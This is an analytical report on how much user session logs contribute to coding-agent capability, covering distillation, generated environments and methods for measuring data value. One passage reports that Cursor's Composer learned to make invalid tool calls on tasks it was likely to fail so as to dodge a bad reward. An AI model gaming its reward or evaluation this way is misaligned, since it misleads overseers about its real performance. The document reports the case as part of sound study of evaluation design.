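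*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes another way to build a strong agent using specialist models. DeepSeek pretrained its larger V4 model on 33 trillion tokens and included agent data in midtraining. It then trained specialists in different fields, each with supervised fine-tuning followed by GRPO.

DeepSeek could grade much of the coding and mathematics with tests. For work without a clear right answer, it prepared rubrics and had the model score its own attempts. DeepSeek used RL to train the model both to do the work and to grade it, and says this needed only a small, varied set of human annotations. This saves a lot of expert time, but a model may overlook the same faults when grading that it missed when doing the work.

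DeepSeek combined more than ten specialists through on-policy distillation. The new model, or student, makes its own attempt at a task, and the specialists supply the probabilities they would have given to each possible next token. Training reduces a weighted sum of the differences:

loss = *w₁* × *D*(*π*, *E₁*) + *w₂* × *D*(*π*, *E₂*) + …

Here *π* is the student, *E₁* and *E₂* are specialists, and the weights *w* reflect how important each one is. The difference *D*, called the KL divergence, is the sum over all possible tokens *y* of

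*π*(*y*) × log [*π*(*y*) / *E*(*y*)]

Suppose the student has a 60% chance of editing the shop's page and a 40% chance of editing its server, while the coding specialist would choose the server 90% of the time. Treating each choice as a single token, *D* is about 0.75. If training shifts the student's chances to 20% and 80%, *D* falls to about 0.04. The student gets this guidance at every token, whereas a test gives it one score for the whole attempt.

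The practice took place on a platform that runs hundreds of thousands of sandboxes at once. The finished model solved 80.6% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 80.8% for Claude Opus 4.6. On MCP Atlas, a test of tool use, it scored 73.6% to Opus's 73.8%. It was further behind on Terminal-Bench 2.0, scoring 67.9% to GPT-5.4's 75.1%. DeepSeek acknowledged that open models still trailed closed ones at coding-agent tasks.

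V4.1-Flash then scored 19.8 points higher on the newer version of DeepSWE than the smaller V4 model, which had scored 54.4%. DeepSeek credits synthesised data and environments, but these may not account for the whole improvement, because it also pretrained V4.1-Flash on 45 trillion tokens instead of 32 trillion.

*DeepSeek-V4* describes private evaluations that DeepSeek built around the main uses of its chatbot and API, including Chinese writing. The paper's description of the training data does not mention customers' logs. Data from the chatbot's many users could not easily have replaced the employees' and partners' coding sessions used to train V4.1-Flash, because requests for Chinese prose contain little about how to repair software.

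### Generating environments with software

Unlike ordinary exam questions, tasks for agents need steps that depend on each other. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi, describes how software can generate a graph of interdependent tool calls. Some dependencies are explicit, as when an agent at the shop must look up an order to get the payment number it needs for a refund. Others are hidden in the state of the system, as when a refund fails until the agent has cancelled the delivery. Xiaomi builds an artificial application with tools that match the graph, and the agent has to work out the order in which to call them.

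Xiaomi also trained its model on code debugging, command-line work and web development. It found that using more computing power for agent RL improved coding, and that the gains carried over to other types of task. This is some evidence against Reed's view that models get better only at what they practise, although all the tasks were digital.

*Rufus-Air* (2026) comes closer to isolating the value of generated environments, because it measures the same model before and after one stage of training. The stage started with 10,000 tasks in 1,000 artificial environments, and filtering left about 2,000 tasks. A program graded the final state after each attempt. This training raised the model's score by 7.8 points on MCP Atlas and by 9.8 points on a retail customer service test. Its scores in mathematics, science and instruction following held steady or rose slightly.

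This gain required no users, and the model improved on tests separate from its training tasks. However, *Rufus-Air* does not compare the artificial tasks with an equal number from real sessions, so users' tasks might have helped more.

Universities are the clearest examples of developers without customers. *QUEST* (2026), from a group at Ohio State University, describes research agents that search for facts and write reports with citations. The group generated all the tasks and the rubrics, which break a good answer into smaller and smaller requirements. Its largest model, with 35 billion parameters, approached or beat closed agents on eight benchmarks. This approach suits research better than negotiation because the web already contains the source material and a grader can check whether a citation supports a claim.

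### Distillation

The account above may overstate what developers with few users achieved on their own, because they may have learned from models whose owners have many users. If users taught Claude to fix the cause of a bug on the server rather than the symptom on the page, a rival could teach its own model the same habit by training it on Claude's repairs, and so benefit from usage data it never collected.

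Distillation is a normal part of training, and some developers document it. In *WEFT* (2026), Kimi K3 produces the worked examples that train much smaller agents, making up to four attempts at each turn. This lets the small agents benefit from anything K3 learned, whatever its source. DeepSeek and Moonshot describe distilling their own specialist models. American developers, including OpenAI, have accused Chinese companies of distilling closed American models too, but the accusations do not show how much ability passed from one model to another.

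DeepSeek's internal distillation method needs the teacher model's probability for every possible token. A company that buys access to a rival's closed model normally gets only finished text and tool calls, which makes distillation harder. The company can still train on these outputs as worked examples, then use RL to improve on them.

Dwarkesh Patel thinks that distillation explains why open models stay so close to the frontier. Epoch AI estimated that open models were about four months behind the best closed ones, and Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports a similar estimate from Mozilla. Patel infers that data is the main driver of progress, because rivals can extract much of the data's effect by asking a model questions. He argues that if progress came mainly from training methods and model designs, rivals would struggle to catch up, because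 they cannot see these in a model's answers.

The argument is incomplete because knowledge also spreads in other ways. Companies publish research, and competitors use it. For example, Kimi K3 compresses its memory of earlier text with a method from DeepSeek, and its developer and DeepSeek have both released detailed descriptions of their training. Closed developers publish less, but researchers can change jobs, and a rival can sometimes reproduce a method after learning only that it works. A short lag is therefore compatible with research being the main driver of capability.

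Patel's claim, even if correct, is about data in general rather than usage data. The teacher model could have gained its abilities from paid experts or artificial environments as easily as from users, and we can't tell which from its answers.

Distillation does make the gap between companies a poor measure of what usage data is worth. Suppose usage data adds *u* points to a leader's score, a rival recovers a share *s* of this through distillation, and the companies are otherwise equal. The remaining gap is

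gap = (1 − *s*) × *u*

If usage data adds 10 points to one developer's score and a rival gains 80% of them through distillation, the gap between the two is 2 points. Someone who ignored distillation would underestimate the value of usage data fivefold. But the same gap would appear if usage data added 2 points and the rival had distilled nothing.

Distillation probably doesn't account for all of Kimi K3's ability. A model that only imitates another will rarely surpass it, yet K3 scored 42% on SWE Marathon, against 35% for Fable 5, 39% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 40% for Opus 4.8. K3 probably also learned from its own practice, although it may have combined the strengths of several teacher models.

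### Compute, staff and undisclosed data

The newcomers also had advantages unrelated to users or environments. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, while K2 had about 1 trillion. Moonshot estimates that changes to K3's design, data and training let it get about 2.5 times as much out of each unit of computing power as K2 did. Some of K3's improvement over K2 would probably have happened even if Moonshot had trained it on K2's tasks.

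A company's own staff can also replace many outside users. Late in K3's development, an early version did most of the Moonshot team's work on making code run faster on AI chips. Those engineers were demanding users who could recognise a bad result. If a developer had 300 engineers who each ran ten agent sessions a day for 250 working days, they would produce 750,000 sessions a year. At the rate Lu and colleagues achieved with public sessions, those would yield about 31,000 practice tasks.

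This is enough for a substantial training programme, and the staff's instructions would come with the code, the tests and permission to use them. But the sessions would cover little outside the company's own work, so Moonshot's engineers can teach an agent a lot about chips but not much about bookkeeping.

Technical reports don't describe everything developers did. A company may not want to admit to using customers' conversations or a rival's model, and it has commercial reasons to keep its best data secret. If a report describes artificial environments in detail and doesn't mention usage logs, that is only moderate evidence that logs were unimportant.

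The record of Anthropic, the leading company, is ambiguous too. By 2026 it had many coding users, and their sessions might have contributed to Fable 5.2's lead. But programmers also choose Claude Code because Anthropic's models are good at coding, so the company would probably have many coding users even if it had learned nothing from their sessions.

Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash are good evidence that a developer can come close to the frontier without a large base of agent users of its own. They don't show that usage data adds little, because neither company has published a comparison of the same model with and without such data, and the closed models that still lead the index all come from companies with far more users. One developer may also be able to do without users only because others have them. If K3 got part of its ability from other companies' models that had improved through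 use, the industry as a whole would still have needed that use, and Moonshot would have found it harder to take the lead than to catch up.

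## How the marginal value of usage data could be measured

To measure marginal value, an experimenter first needs a number for capability. For an agent, this can be its success rate on long tasks it has never seen. Let *A*(*U*, *X*) be the agent that results from training on usage data *U* and other inputs *X*, and let *s*(*A*, *t*) be 1 if agent *A* completes task *t* and 0 if it fails. The marginal value of an extra amount Δ*U* is then

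*V* = E[*s*(*A*(*U* + Δ*U*, *X*), *t*)] − E[*s*(*A*(*U*, *X*), *t*)]

E is an average over held-out tasks, attempts at each task and training runs, since training twice on the same data gives slightly different agents.

*X* includes the base model, the other data and the computing power. Training on the new logs takes extra computing power, so the agent without them should get the same extra amount for more practice on its existing tasks. Otherwise the experiment partly measures the value of more training.

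The held-out tasks must be newer than the logs and come from other projects, because a log can contain a task's answer. They must also resemble the work people use agents for. *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows* (2026) describes 4,782 sessions by software engineers using JetBrains' programming tools. New features and bug fixes make up 93.8% of the SWE-Bench Pro benchmark, but well under half of users' messages in the longer sessions. Users also asked for explanations, plans and reviews. A test made up of bug fixes could miss gains in that work. If the tasks came only from an AI developer's own product, a better fit to that product could be mistaken for greater capability. Using both kinds of test would help to distinguish fit from capability.

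### Average value, marginal value and value for money

Suppose a developer has already trained on two batches of each of three kinds of data. The figures are invented.

| Data | Average gain per batch so far | Gain from the next batch | Cost of the next batch | Gain per $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usage logs | 3.0 points | 0.3 points | $2 million | 1.5 points |
| AI-made tasks | 2.5 points | 1.0 points | $4 million | 2.5 points |
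| Expert-made tasks | 2.0 points | 1.5 points | $25 million | 0.6 points |

Logs have the highest average value, expert-made tasks have the highest marginal value, and AI-made tasks are the best value for money. It could therefore be true both that this agent's capability came largely from logs and that the developer should now buy something other than logs.

The value of one kind of data also depends on the others. If logs alone add 4 points, purchased tasks alone add 4 and both together add 5, removing either lowers the score by only 1 point. Those losses sum to 2 points, although the two sources together add 5. Data Shapley averages each source's contribution over every order in which the developer could have added them, which gives 2.5 points each. But it requires training a separate agent on every combination of sources, including none, which means four agents for two sources and 1,024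 for ten.

### Removing the logs or replacing them

The most direct experiment is to train the agent again without the logs. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, come closest to this for coding agents. They used the sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected to teach a user simulator how real programmers give instructions and object to mistakes. The simulator discussed programming tasks with an assistant, and the researchers then trained a 4-billion-parameter model to complete the work. They trained another copy of the model using a simulator that had only a generic description of users.

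They tested both on the 109 tasks of *SWE-Together*, with two attempts at each. Without the user models learned from real sessions, the number of tasks on which the average of the two attempts reached the pass mark fell from 18 to 14, but the share of successful attempts fell only from 20.6% to 20.2%, a difference of one attempt in 218. On 706 programming problems that involve no conversation, the score fell by 3.3 points, but the standard error of that difference would be about 2.6 points if the two sets of results were independent. The average score across three benchmarks was 34.0 with the learned user models, 32.0 with the generic simulator and 28.2 with no simulated conversations.

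The generic version also lacked a large set of user profiles, many of which a language model had written as variations on real ones. Real sessions may therefore explain only part of the difference between the versions. The experiment used logs only to simulate users, not as rewards or examples to imitate.

No leading developer has published this kind of comparison for its own agent. Tencent compared code-completion models trained with and without logs, but completing a line of code is a single step rather than a multi-step task. Even fully retraining an agent without the logs would understate their value. If engineers read the shop's session and then built an environment around the discount bug, the environment would remain after the session was deleted from the training data.

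A developer could instead replace the logs with synthetic or expert data that costs the same. *SWE-Trail* (2026) is a good model for such an experiment, although it tests ways of collecting agent traces, not usage logs. Every version trains on five traces for each of the same 300 programming issues, with the same background data and three separate training runs. One control selects its five traces from ten independent attempts at each issue. This is a fair comparison because *SWE-Trail*'s main method also makes ten attempts per issue, using the first five to guide the other five.

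*SWE-Trail* holds the number of traces fixed. Comparing sources by cost instead would require a price for the logs, which will look very cheap if the developer counts only storage but may look expensive if it includes the cost of running a free product to attract users. A replacement experiment also shows only which source is better, not how much the logs would add for a developer that can afford both.

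### Training on increasing amounts

Training on several amounts of data shows whether the gains are levelling off. The best example is the experiment with Cliqz's search results. For agents, a developer could train on 10,000, 100,000 and 1 million sessions and fit a curve to the results.

Small measurement errors can greatly change the estimate from the curve. Suppose the three amounts of data raise an agent's score by 2.0, 3.0 and 3.5 points. The gain halves with each tenfold increase in data, so the next 9 million sessions should add 0.25 points. If the middle result had been 2.75 instead, each tenfold increase would have added 0.75 points, and the next 9 million sessions should add the same amount, three times the first estimate.

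Outside researchers could run a small version of this experiment. Baumann and colleagues maintain a growing public collection of nearly 18,000 sessions, covering more than 700 code repositories. At the rate Lu and colleagues achieved, those sessions would yield about 740 practice tasks. Researchers could compare agents trained on 185, 370 and 740 of these tasks, but the results would reveal little about the value of a market leader's ten-millionth session.

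### Live tests

The results of a live A/B test reflect everything that matters to users, but users may give a better agent harder work.

*When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) gives an example in which an old model and a new one write emails. Both produce a usable reply to 90% of routine requests, but the new model's replies are more often excellent. On difficult requests, the new model succeeds 70% of the time and the old one 30%. Users who receive an excellent reply try something difficult next, while those who receive a merely usable one make another routine request. Over two rounds, the new model succeeds 81.1% of the time and the old one 86.7%, even though the new model is at least as good at both kinds of request.

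An A/B test and a fixed benchmark measure different quantities. Li splits the A/B result into the difference in performance on the same requests and the effect of changes in what users ask for. Companies could make live results easier to interpret by reporting the mix of tasks and the success rate for each type of task.

User satisfaction is also a poor measure of finished work. *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (2025) reports a correlation of only 0.117 between satisfaction and whether users uploaded code to a shared project, which means satisfaction explains about 1.4% of the variation in uploads.

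The rules for excluding sessions can also distort results. At first, Cursor discarded sessions in which Composer made an invalid tool call. Jackson and colleagues found that Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, and so avoided a bad reward. This would have looked like an improvement in any test that excluded those sessions.

Cursor's live test is the best published example for a coding agent. Isolating the value of users' reactions would have required comparing at least three versions of the agent on the same held-out tasks: the original, one trained live, and one trained on simulated tasks with the same computing power.

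Tan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience*, avoid changes in users' requests by giving a learning agent and a frozen copy the same sequence of tasks. If *uₜ* is the score on task *t*, the average gain over *T* tasks is

*J* = (1/*T*) × the sum of [*uₜ*(learning agent) − *uₜ*(frozen copy)]

The testbed includes 2,000 office tasks and 1,800 AI research tasks for learning, plus 200 held-out tasks in each field. The agent makes one live attempt at each learning task and receives feedback once. However, the feedback comes from a simulated user with a detailed scoring guide, so it is much more reliable than most real users' reactions.

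The experiment also shows that the value of a session depends on how the developer uses it. Training on the single live attempt leaves better approaches unexplored. Tan and colleagues got larger gains by having the agent make more attempts from a saved copy of the starting state and grade them itself, using the user's feedback as a guide. A company that used the weaker method to value its logs would underestimate how much they could improve an agent.

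### Estimating the value of individual sessions

Researchers use data attribution to try to estimate how much each training example contributed, without retraining the model. This is especially hard in RL, because removing one attempt from the training data changes the model, and the changed model then makes different attempts.

*RL-IF* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) defines the value of an attempt by removing that attempt, replaying the rest of the training and comparing the final models. It estimates this value by following the effect of a small change through later updates. In a simulated moon-landing task, some attempts that looked harmful at first proved helpful in later training.

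On two simulated robots that learn to move, the estimates had correlations of only 0.19 and 0.22 with the results of actual retraining, compared with 0.06 and 0.14 for a simpler method. Even so, using the estimates to remove bad examples made training more efficient. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) uses attribution in a similar way to filter a language model's attempts.

The usual methods have further problems with language models. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) cites findings that they become unstable and inaccurate on large networks. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites evidence that their estimates can correspond only weakly to the actual effects of removing or reweighting data.

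Adding up the values of individual sessions would also be misleading. If 1,000 sessions contain the same payment fault, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, so each appears to have almost no value. But removing all 1,000 could leave the agent unable to fix the fault. Attribution is more promising for finding useful sessions than for valuing the whole collection.

### When the rules change

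A change in privacy settings can act as a natural experiment because it alters the supply of usage data at a known time. One candidate is GitHub's April 2026 change, when it began training on individual Copilot users' sessions by default, except for users who had already opted out.

The value of the new data could be estimated by comparing programming languages. Suppose that success rose by 3.0 points in languages that gained many new sessions and by 2.2 points in languages that gained few. If both sets of languages would otherwise have improved equally, the extra data would appear to have added 0.8 points. Comparing individual customers with business customers, whose sessions GitHub excludes, wouldn't show the data's value, because both groups could use the models trained on it.

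That condition might not hold, because GitHub could have bought more tasks in the popular languages, or skills learned in one language could have helped with another. An outsider would also need to know how many sessions each language gained and when GitHub first released a model trained on those sessions.

In a closer example, also from search, a Chinese trial cut off a smaller company from the market leader's search suggestions. An agent developer could learn more from a similar interruption if it kept the rest of its model's training unchanged.

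### How many tasks an experiment needs

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of tasks needed to detect a difference. For an 80% chance of detecting a real gain of *δ* at the usual 5% significance level, it is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × *v* / *δ*²

Here *v* is the variance of the difference between the two agents' scores. If both succeed about half the time, each score has a variance of 0.25. With separate tasks for each agent, *v* is 0.5, so detecting a gain of one percentage point takes about 40,000 independent tasks per agent. With 500 tasks each, the test can reliably detect only gains of about nine points or more.

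Pairing, which means giving both agents the same tasks, removes much of the noise from some tasks being harder than others. Repeated attempts average out luck. With *K* attempts at each task,

*v* = *ω*² + (*σ_A*² + *σ_B*²)/*K*

Here *ω*² measures how much the gap between the agents' true success rates varies from task to task, and *σ_A*² and *σ_B*² measure the random variation between each agent's attempts at the same task. If success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, *σ_A*² and *σ_B*² are each about 1/6. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared two training runs from the same starting model on SWE-bench Verified. The standard deviation due to the choice of tasks was about a sixth of that due to single attempts, which makes *ω*² about 0.009 in this example.

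| Test | Smallest gain detectable with 500 tasks | Tasks needed to detect 1 point | Attempts per agent for 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different tasks, one attempt each | 8.9 points | 39,200 | 39,200 |
| Same tasks, one attempt each | 7.3 points | 26,900 | 26,900 |
| Same tasks, 10 attempts each | 2.6 points | 3,340 | 33,400 |
| Same tasks, 36 attempts each | 1.7 points | 1,450 | 52,300 |

Repeated attempts greatly reduce the number of tasks needed but not the total number of attempts. This still saves money because tasks cost much more than attempts. At the mid-2026 price of $5,000 each, 26,900 new coding tasks would cost about $135 million, while 1,450 would cost about $7 million. Attempts cost between $0.44 and $4.14 each, the range for Composer and Opus on an independent index, so running both agents 52,300 times each would cost between about $46,000 and $433,000. Longer tasks would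 cost more.

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) used 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified to measure how much agents' scores vary by chance. A single agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points across ten runs. At the typical level of noise, detecting a one-point gain required about 36 runs per agent, and detecting a two-point gain required nine. These figures apply only to that benchmark's 500 tasks, and an agent could be better on those without being better on a different 500.

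The calculations also assume that tasks are independent. Miller describes a reading test with several questions about each passage, where accounting for the grouping of questions by passage made the standard error about three times as large. Ten bugs from the shop's checkout would likewise provide less evidence than ten bugs from different programs, so a test should include many projects and users.

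Training adds noise that repeating the test cannot remove. If the scores of otherwise identical models have a standard deviation of one point, detecting a one-point gain would take about 16 training runs of each version. A developer could afford that with a small model but probably not with its largest.

### What the same money could buy

A set of usage logs is worth buying or collecting only if it improves the agent more than spending the same amount on purpose-built tasks would. Barber and Denain reported in early 2026 that such tasks cost $200 to $2,000 each, so 10,000 of them would cost $2 million to $20 million. Training on them at about $2,400 a task would add $24 million, for a total of $26 million to $44 million.

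Turning logs into practice tasks saves the purchase price but not the cost of computing power. Even if a log-based task were free, training on it would cost about $2,400. A task bought for $2,000 would cost about $4,400 including training, so it would be better value if it improved the agent more than about 1.8 times as much. A task bought for $200 would need to improve the agent only about 8% more than a free one.

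The developer must also process the sessions that never become tasks. The table shows the most it could spend on each recorded session, including filtering, privacy checks and building a grader, before buying tasks would be cheaper.

| Share of sessions that become tasks | Sessions needed for 10,000 tasks | Break-even cost per session, $200 task | Break-even cost per session, $2,000 task |
|---|---|---|---|
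| 4.1%, as with Lu and colleagues | 242,000 | $8.27 | $83 |
| 0.97%, as in *SWE-Together* | 1.03 million | $1.94 | $19 |

An automated pipeline might easily cost less than these amounts, especially since good coding tasks now cost $5,000 or more. But spending an hour of a programmer's time on each session would make the logs uneconomic in most of these cases. The comparison also assumes that the tasks are equally good. Wang, Su and colleagues found, in work on chatbots, that ordinary training methods are very sensitive to noise in users' feedback, so skimping on filtering could lead to expensive failures.

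Some costs of usage data don't appear in the processing budget. A leak of private code could lead to lawsuits, and demanding more data from customers could drive them to a rival. But the same logs can also be used to provide rewards, find faults and train user simulators, so assigning the whole cost to practice tasks would overstate what those tasks cost.

### Why companies publish so little, and what would help

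Barber and Denain say that companies build environments themselves partly to hide their training priorities. Exclusive rights to an environment or task cost about four to five times as much as shared rights, which suggests that companies care a great deal about keeping useful training material from their rivals.

Companies could also find either result awkward to publish. If they published evidence that usage data adds a lot, rivals would learn what to collect and competition regulators might take notice. Evidence that it adds little would make it harder to persuade users to share their sessions. These incentives don't show whether companies have run the experiment or what they found.

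A useful disclosure would include the number of sessions the developer used, when it collected them and what kinds of users they came from. It would also specify whether the logs supplied examples to imitate, rewards or new tasks, and what the comparison model received instead. Results for at least two amounts of data would show whether the gains from adding data were shrinking, and a separate estimate of processing costs would show whether buying tasks might have been better value.

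The developer should report the number of training runs, the score on each set of held-out tasks and the uncertainty in the difference. An outside organisation could choose the tasks and keep them private. If the full-size model cost too much, the developer could run the comparison on a smaller one, although the value of logs might change with the model's size. The developer could publish these figures without revealing any user's session.
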